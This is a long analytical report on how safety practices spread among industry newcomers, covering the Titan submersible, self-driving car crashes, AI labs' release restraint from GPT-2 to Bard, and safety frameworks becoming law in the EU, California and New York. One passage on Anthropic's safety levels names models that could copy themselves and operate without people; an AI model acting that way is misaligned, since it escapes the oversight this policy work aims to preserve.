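OceanGate seems to have remained an exception, so it didn't lower its industry's norm the way Lyft and Sidecar lowered theirs. Its accident hasn't yet turned the norm into binding law either. The Coast Guard's board made 17 recommendations, according to HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster*. Canada's transport department issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles in April 2026, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada points out that it is unenforceable. The board wants the international guidelines to become compulsory. The Coast Guard would have referred Rush for possible prosecution, but he was dead, and his company had shut down.

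### Self-driving cars: one careful leader and three rivals

Waymo, which began in 2009 as a project inside Google, had been testing self-driving cars for years when Uber set up its own unit in 2015. California required a permit for such tests, but it cost only $150, too little to protect incumbents from new competitors. In December 2016 Uber put cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit, arguing that the rule didn't cover cars with a person behind the wheel. The state cancelled the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no permit.

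On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and its own software delayed hard braking by a second to avoid false alarms. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. The board also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight. Uber improved its procedures after the crash and sold the unit in 2020.

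Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, got much further and had permits to carry passengers without a driver in San Francisco. It had adopted the practice of publishing safety data, including comparisons in which its cars did better than human drivers, but it was not candid about a serious crash. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first accounts to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with the federal government. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

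Waymo has published far more evidence than its rivals. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By its own analysis, they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo explained its methods and released data that others could check, although it chose the comparison. We can't yet conclude much about deaths from these figures, because American driving involves roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or only one or two over the distance Waymo's cars had driven. Crash statistics also leave out some dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin.

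Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to intervene if necessary. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes. Outside observers estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 miles per crash. That figure isn't comparable with Waymo's 91%, because it includes minor bumps and depends on an estimated mileage. The details are hard to judge because Tesla asked the federal regulator to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information, while Waymo let the public read its own.

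### Whether Waymo's practice became the norm

The Waymo practices that spread furthest are the ones governments required. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order came three years after Herzberg's death, so the accident alone didn't produce it. In June 2025 the agency relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash and no longer requiring them to report the most minor damage. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the public can count a company's crashes but often can't calculate its crash rate.

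Companies could still choose whether to publish their mileage, methods and a comparison with human drivers, and Tesla, a large competitor, didn't do so in its first months in the market. Waymo became the leading American robotaxi company partly because two less careful rivals left after accidents. Their departure raised the average standard of the firms that remained, but didn't oblige the next entrant to meet it.

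### What separated these newcomers from those that complied

New airlines and drug companies needed a government's permission before they could sell anything, and the first genetic engineering firms expected Congress to regulate them at any moment. Lyft and Sidecar started selling rides without waiting for permission, and by the time most regulators had formed a view, a ban would have taken away a service that voters were already using.

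It also mattered whether a newcomer could avoid a regulator by going somewhere else. An airline that wanted American passengers had to satisfy a single federal regulator. Uber could move its test cars to Arizona, and OceanGate could try another Coast Guard office and finally operate on the high seas.

The newcomers' hiring also made a difference. Genentech and the new airlines could recruit people already trained in the existing precautions, while Lyft's drivers mostly came from outside the taxi trade. OceanGate hired people who knew the industry's norms but then got rid of several who insisted on them.

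These explanations overlap, and three industries are too few to show which matters most. Tesla allows a narrower comparison because in 2025 the same company ran ride services under different rules in Texas and California. The driver's seat was usually empty in Austin, where Tesla then needed no state permit for driverless cars. Tesla kept a person behind the wheel in the San Francisco area, where it lacked the permits to carry passengers without a driver.

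## Release restraint at leading AI labs and how newcomers ended it, 2019 to early 2023

In 2019, AI developers could publish a language model without anyone's permission, so any precautions were voluntary. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write new text. OpenAI, then a small research company, had trained an unusually fluent one called GPT-2 and used it to test whether delaying a release could make it safer.

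### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this to concern that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called its decision an experiment. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

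In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release and published a larger version of GPT-2, with two more to follow.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

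Between release stages, outside researchers studied the larger versions. OpenAI reported in August that other developers had also held back their biggest models, and it named the software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its model "equivalent in size" to the ones already public. Nobody could have punished these developers for releasing more. They seem to have copied a prominent firm at a time when nobody knew which precautions worked, much as DiMaggio and Powell would have expected.

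More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by then. Connor Leahy, one of the replicators, trained a model of the same size and decided in June not to publish it. The decision made little difference because the copy was poor. On one test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, his model scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7, according to Leahy's *Addendum*.

Later in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, a group at Brown University published a full-size replication of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and stressed that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done it. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They adapted code that the Allen Institute's team had published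 while withholding its own largest model, so a developer could make replication easier even if it kept its weights private.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Larger models from other developers were already public by then, but OpenAI had continued its staged release to give the field a complete example of one. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but also that researchers had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered not accurate enough to use alone.

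The lack of misuse could mean that delaying GPT-2's release helped, or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI concluded that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible" and that staged release would probably be a key part of responsible publication. But the cost of replication kept falling, and by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

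### GPT-3 and EleutherAI, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI restricted GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a way it could keep in place indefinitely. In June 2020 it began offering the model through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's answers back while OpenAI kept the weights. Customers had to apply for access until OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

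An API lets a developer keep control of a model and charge for every request. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep GPT-3's weights private that it had lacked with GPT-2.

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy had helped to found, set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and GPT-J in June 2021, along with the training data. GPT-J came out 12 months after OpenAI's API but had only six billion parameters, so it replicated the method more than the full model. More than 1,000 researchers in a project called BigScience developed BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, and released it in July 2022, about 25 months after the API.

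These open releases didn't persuade the large companies to publish their weights. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) compared how prominent models from 2018 to 2022 were first released and found that limited access became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Withholding weights probably remained effective more because training was expensive than because developers agreed on it. Two students could copy GPT-2, but most newcomers couldn't afford to train a model like GPT-3.

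### Image generators in 2022

Image generators were cheaper to build, and a newcomer caught up much faster. In April 2022, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI gave a limited number of users access through its own website, where it could filter their requests. Google presented a similar model, Imagen, in May and gave the public no access, citing possible misuse and biases in the model's training data.

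Stability AI, a young London company, released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, four months after OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 and three months after Google presented Imagen. Before publishing the weights, Stability AI offered the model on its own computers, a staged release adapted from OpenAI's practice. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later. The staged release lasted days instead of the months OpenAI had taken, which left little time for study.

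Stable Diffusion came with a content filter and a licence that banned certain uses, but the company couldn't enforce either on downloaded copies. Imagen's secrecy also had a drawback, because outsiders can't examine how a model depicts people when they see only samples the developer has picked, perhaps of animals or silhouettes.

In late September, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI let anyone sign up for DALL-E 2. The timing suggests competitive pressure, but OpenAI attributed the change to better filters and lessons from early users, and both explanations may be true. Stable Diffusion may have led OpenAI to drop the waiting list sooner, but OpenAI still kept the weights private when it started selling API access in November.

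### What Google held back before ChatGPT

In chatbots, Google was the incumbent and OpenAI the entrant. Google presented a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, and its team wanted a limited release like GPT-2's. Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to 9to5Google (2023), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. So within a year, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-2 had become a precedent for engineers at a much larger company, though their leaders considered that approach too permissive.

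Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, asked to give outside researchers access to the company's chatbot and later to demonstrate it publicly. Executives repeatedly refused, and in 2021 the pair quit to start their own company, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business. Google presented a newer chatbot model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and from August 2022 the public could try a limited version in an experimental app.

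Google's executives explained their restraint to employees in December 2022. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, said Google had much more "reputational risk" than a startup and that the technology wasn't ready for a broad launch, according to a CNBC report in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. People rely on Google for facts, and chatbots made things up.

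Google also had self-interested reasons for caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint from The Washington Post, draws on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. Some Google staff attributed the caution to fear of bad publicity. A single answer from a chatbot would also leave less room for advertisements than a page of links, and might make Google liable if the answer was harmful. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, thought Google lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation.

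These motives are hard to separate because, until late 2022, they were all reasons for caution. Holding back protected users from errors as well as the search business.

### What changed after November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in its first five days. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post that the underlying technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

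The public also seemed to forgive a newcomer more readily. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for summarising science, after three days of criticism over inaccurate and biased answers. ChatGPT, released later that month, also made factual errors, but a Google employee told the Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for". Shavell's judgment-proof firm takes less care because it has few assets to lose, and OpenAI similarly had less reputation to lose.

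Google's executive review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and the company planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. A January 2023 New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes three changes to Google's reviews. Google used a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" to push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Development teams would do some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

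Bloomberg followed with an investigation based on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need a full score on child safety, but a fairness score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, instead of 99.

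Google then tested its chatbot, Bard, on its own staff. One tester reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, another employee called Bard "worse than useless" and wrote "please do not launch" in a note that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. Members of Gennai's team judged in March that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Google opened it to the public that month anyway and called it an experiment.

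### How firm the evidence is

Google refused even small releases for about two and a half years after presenting Meena, but it launched a public chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. Competition is a well-supported explanation for the change, since Google's executives discussed ChatGPT with their staff and the Times's account links Google's plans to it.

The evidence on the review process is thinner. The description of the Green Lane comes from a single slide presentation. The Times wrote that Google had "established" the process, while the Post, citing the Times, wrote "proposed". Gennai's remark about fairness was advice at a meeting, and Bloomberg doesn't report which score Bard received.

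People familiar with the Bard decision told Bloomberg that Gennai had overruled the team's risk evaluation. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. The accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both, Google launched Bard after its reviewers had raised concerns.

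Most of the Google employees who spoke to Bloomberg did so anonymously, and unhappy staff may be more willing to talk to reporters. Some employees said Google had done enough checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Two said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, so Google may have dropped a cautious habit more than a formal safeguard.

Google's own analysis found that OpenAI, the entrant, had better tools than Google for identifying hateful, sexual, violent and toxic content.

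### What disappeared and what lasted

The table shows how long each restraint lasted. The rival release is the first to give the public something comparable to what the developer had withheld.

| Model | Announced | Withheld | Months until a rival release | Months until the developer's own wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Full-size model | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Weights and open sign-up | 25 (12 for a much smaller model) | 17 for open sign-up; weights stayed private |
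| LaMDA | May 2021 | Most public access | 18 | 22, as Bard |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Weights and open sign-up | 4 | 6 for open sign-up; weights stayed private |
| Imagen | May 2022 | All public access | 3 | Still closed in February 2023 |

By early 2023, large companies no longer withheld finished models from the public by default. A developer could still withhold one because of a specific danger, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but it had to explain why.

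The practice of providing access through a developer's own website or API survived. OpenAI and Google offered ChatGPT and Bard this way, with rules about what users could do. OpenAI had done this since GPT-3, whereas Google had previously been stricter, which suggests that OpenAI, the entrant, set the norm for access to chatbots. The norm had not been tested much, though, because controlled access protects a developer's revenue as well as the public.

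The practice of documenting models also survived. OpenAI published a model card with the full GPT-2, using a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, and later produced longer system cards for its main models. Writing a card is a small burden compared with delaying a launch, and a developer can describe a risk in detail and still release the model.

### The 2019 argument about cooperation

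While GPT-2's staged release was still under way, three OpenAI researchers argued that competition could discourage careful AI development. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote that such care costs money and takes time, and that delay is especially damaging to a company if the first to launch gains a lasting advantage. A company that cuts its testing can get ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. All of them may end up with riskier products and roughly the same positions in the race. This is a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them be careful but none wants to be careful alone.

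In their model, each of two companies either cooperates by developing responsibly or defects by rushing. If *p* is the probability that the rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone rushes, and *d* if both rush. Cooperation becomes more attractive as *p*, *a* and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall.

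Suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. The company should then be careful if it thinks the chance of its rival being careful is above two-thirds. If the value of rushing alone rises from 8 to 12, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Google's behaviour fits this fairly well. ChatGPT's popularity suggested that *c* was large. It also made *b* look worse, since Google was now holding back while OpenAI wasn't. Askell and colleagues expected close competitors to have the most trouble cooperating, and Google already had a comparable chatbot that it could launch quickly.

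The model fits these events less closely in two respects. First, Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage for the first mover but conceded that there might not be one. Google launched its chatbot late and was still a leading developer in 2026, so the advantage may have been smaller than its executives feared. But the model uses the payoffs a company expects, and fear of falling behind can be enough to make it rush. Second, Google's earlier restraint was partly commercial caution, so some of what competition eroded was not a safety measure.

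The argument explains the open replications less well. The Brown students and EleutherAI's volunteers weren't trying to win a market, so better incentives for companies would not have stopped their releases. The students also thought that publishing was the responsible choice. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that differing views of the risk can make cooperation harder, but their model doesn't include a developer that regards openness itself as the precaution.

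GPT-2 also provides some evidence that AI developers will restrain themselves voluntarily, since several held back their largest models without any contract or penalty. But they had little revenue at stake because text generators weren't yet a large business, and it took only one group that disagreed to make the full-size model public.

Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first, don't keep cutting safety to beat each other to market. They thought regulation, liability and customers had most likely raised the minimum level of safety a company could get away with. In March 2023 Google's senior leaders could approve Bard over their reviewers' concerns without asking any regulator.

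## How one lab's safety policy became an industry practice and then law, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments in all. The companies agreed to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no system for checking that they did.

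The July text applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company behind the leaders had no obligations until it overtook them. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This extended the obligations to companies behind the frontier, such as Cohere and Stability AI.

It took about two years to get from these promises to binding rules:

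| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies sign the White House commitments |
| September 2023 | Eight more sign; Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments |
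| July 2024 | Apple signs the White House commitments |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the frameworks promised in Seoul |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its Code of Practice |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; 12 companies have frameworks |

### The if-then promise

Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 dealt only with catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program was at level 1. Anthropic put its Claude 2 at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and thought its rivals' models probably belonged there too. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse,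 or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people.

The promise worked like this:

1. Anthropic describes a dangerous level of ability, and the safeguards for it, before training a model that might reach that level.
2. It tests its models for warning signs during training.
3. If a model reaches the level, Anthropic tightens its security before training further, and its controls on use before releasing the model.
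4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it pauses training or delays the release.

A company that promises to pause if its models become dangerous gives up little at first, because most of the sacrifice comes later, and only if the models do become dangerous. That probably helped the idea spread. It also meant that a company could adopt the policy years before anyone learned whether it would pause.

Anthropic credited this structure to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also traces the concept to METR. So outsiders designed the norm and a leading developer adopted it first, a little like Genentech accepting rules that university scientists had helped write.

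### Imitation or common pressure

Anthropic's claim that two rivals followed it within a few months fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and four days before a summit in Seoul where governments wanted companies to promise such frameworks.

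The order of publication is weak evidence of imitation, because governments were asking all the leading companies for the same thing. In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary asked them to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Under it, a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause, according to UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic's policy has a similar structure and almost the same name.

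Seven companies answered the British request. In an update written for the summit, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework it was developing (AGORA, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*). The published record doesn't show whether OpenAI was following Anthropic, responding to the request, or carrying out a plan it already had.

The British government had borrowed the idea too. It noted that several companies were already putting capability scaling into practice, and it had consulted companies, academics and campaigners. Most likely, METR's idea and Anthropic's example shaped the government's request, and that request then spread the idea to the other companies.

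At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later. OpenAI said on the day that the commitments were in line with steps it had already taken. The commitments so required little new from the three leading developers, but they gave the others a deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in February 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November and noted that over half of the frameworks had appeared that year.

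*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 12 companies that had published frameworks had also signed the Seoul commitments. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. This suggests that the pledge mattered, because if companies had only been copying the leaders, some that hadn't signed should have published too. However, companies that were willing to publish a framework were also more likely to sign.

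The pledge alone wasn't enough to get every signatory to publish. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The commitments included no penalty for failing to publish.

### What the followers copied

METR checked which elements of the original idea appeared in each of the 12 frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
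|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The 12 frameworks share only the elements that constrain a company least. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, so their commitments don't depend on a model reaching a given capability. Four companies don't say when they would stop developing a model.

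Where thresholds exist, they are often similar. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education. OpenAI's covers meaningful help to a "novice" with basic relevant training, and G42's refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. The similarity suggests a common source, but it could as easily be a small circle of biosecurity experts as Anthropic's text.

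The best evidence that the practice spread in substance comes from 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The three rivals did this within months of one another, but none had to halt a model to do so, and all three had reputations to protect.

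### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues measured how much the frameworks commit companies to. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and drew their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase such as "we may consider", and two others checked the scores for consistency.

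Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, as nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have tripled their score by copying their peers.

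The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Risk committees and internal audits are routine in banks, so AI companies didn't need to invent them. In risk analysis, the best provisions combined would score only 39%, so the industry may lack good methods to copy.

These scores suggest that followers copied the type of document more than its contents. A company that had copied Anthropic's policy word for word would have scored 34%. But some specific provisions did spread. Only Anthropic tied its tests to both elapsed time and increases in computing power, though Naver came close, with tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the 12 set hardly any schedule for testing.

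On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). G42 had the only formal management committee for AI risk and promised yearly external audits. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. Nvidia committed to regular safety drills.

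There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall with 24%. They also point out that a company far from the frontier can promise more because it faces less pressure to follow through. An if-then commitment is easiest to make for a company that doesn't expect to meet the condition that triggers it.

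Leading developers sometimes loosened safety frameworks that others might copy. Google DeepMind's second framework set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The third version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this and similar changes. However, they scored the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, which may be better or worse.

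### Did companies keep their White House promises?

Wang and colleagues examined what companies had published about their conduct. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched the 16 signatories' own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

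| Company | Signed | White House score | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 34% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | none scored |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 16% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | none scored |
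| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | none scored |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 8% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | none scored |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | none scored |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | none scored |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | none scored |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | none scored |

The average score was 53%. Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped sell the product, such as reporting what their models could do, which all 16 did. At least ten scored zero on protecting model weights, though some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, and some barely developed models of their own. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

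Early signatories did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. But the Forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection, so the data can't separate the effect of joining from the effect of signing early.

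Inflection signed early, stayed outside the Forum and scored 37%, so signing early didn't guarantee a high score. Inflection is an imperfect test case, because Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because the rubric gave points for belonging to a group that shares information on risks. At most two of the 30 indicators gave points this way, which could account for about 7 of the 34 points separating members from non-members.

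Company size explains little of the ranking. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic was much smaller and came second.

A company's exposure fits the scores better. The six highest scorers all offered powerful general-purpose models under their own names, and governments and journalists were already watching them. The White House approached the most prominent developers first, so signing early partly reflects how exposed a company was. Many of the later signatories had other main businesses, such as chips or office software, and some of the commitments hardly applied to them.

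This doesn't establish that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, and they had no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. Their method also favours companies that publish a lot, which may be why Google scored so well here but only slightly above the median on its framework, which made few firm commitments.

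### What legislators kept and what they dropped

California's first attempt to turn such practices into law, SB 1047, went well beyond them. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have put duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. The industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Legislators had added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause before it became law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed. California and New York ended up requiring,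 at most, roughly what the leading developers already did.

CSIS doesn't credit any one company or government with this outcome. It describes rules and company practice as evolving together, because the same few developers, academics and campaign groups took part everywhere. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead work on the European code, co-wrote the report that California commissioned after the veto, and helped score the White House commitments.

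In 2025 Anthropic tried to influence the debates on the state bills by proposing a transparency law for the largest developers only. This looks more like the case of a firm known for quality that prefers a legal minimum below its own practice than like Arco asking California to base its fuel standards on Arco's own gasoline. Anthropic's proposal left out small rivals, so it would be an odd way to raise their costs, and it was lighter than Anthropic's own policy, with no requirement to secure model weights. Anthropic may also have asked only for what it thought could pass.

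### The European code and those who refused it

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives developers of the most powerful models four extra duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep it secure. The Act is vague about how to meet these duties, so the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A developer that signs the Code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable ones.

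Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed by August 2025. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Mistral, a newcomer, signed the summit pledge in Seoul but then published no framework. It made a firmer commitment in response to a legal duty in its home market, signing the European code, which requires signatories to give the regulator a framework that meets set criteria.

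### Which newcomers the laws bind

All three laws define whom they cover by the amount of computing used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or ones the regulator designates | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
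| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Same as California |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

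The American threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, is ten times the European one. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above the American threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about 15 more above the European one. These estimates miss models whose developers keep their training secret. None of the three models was Anthropic's, but Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025.

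In California, a developer that meets the computing test but not the revenue test has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and doesn't have to publish a framework. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's figures, so even a fast-growing newcomer has some time before the full rules apply. The test spares small firms the fixed costs that tend to favour incumbents, but it also exempts from the full rules some of the firms with the fewest assets, which have the least to lose from an accident.

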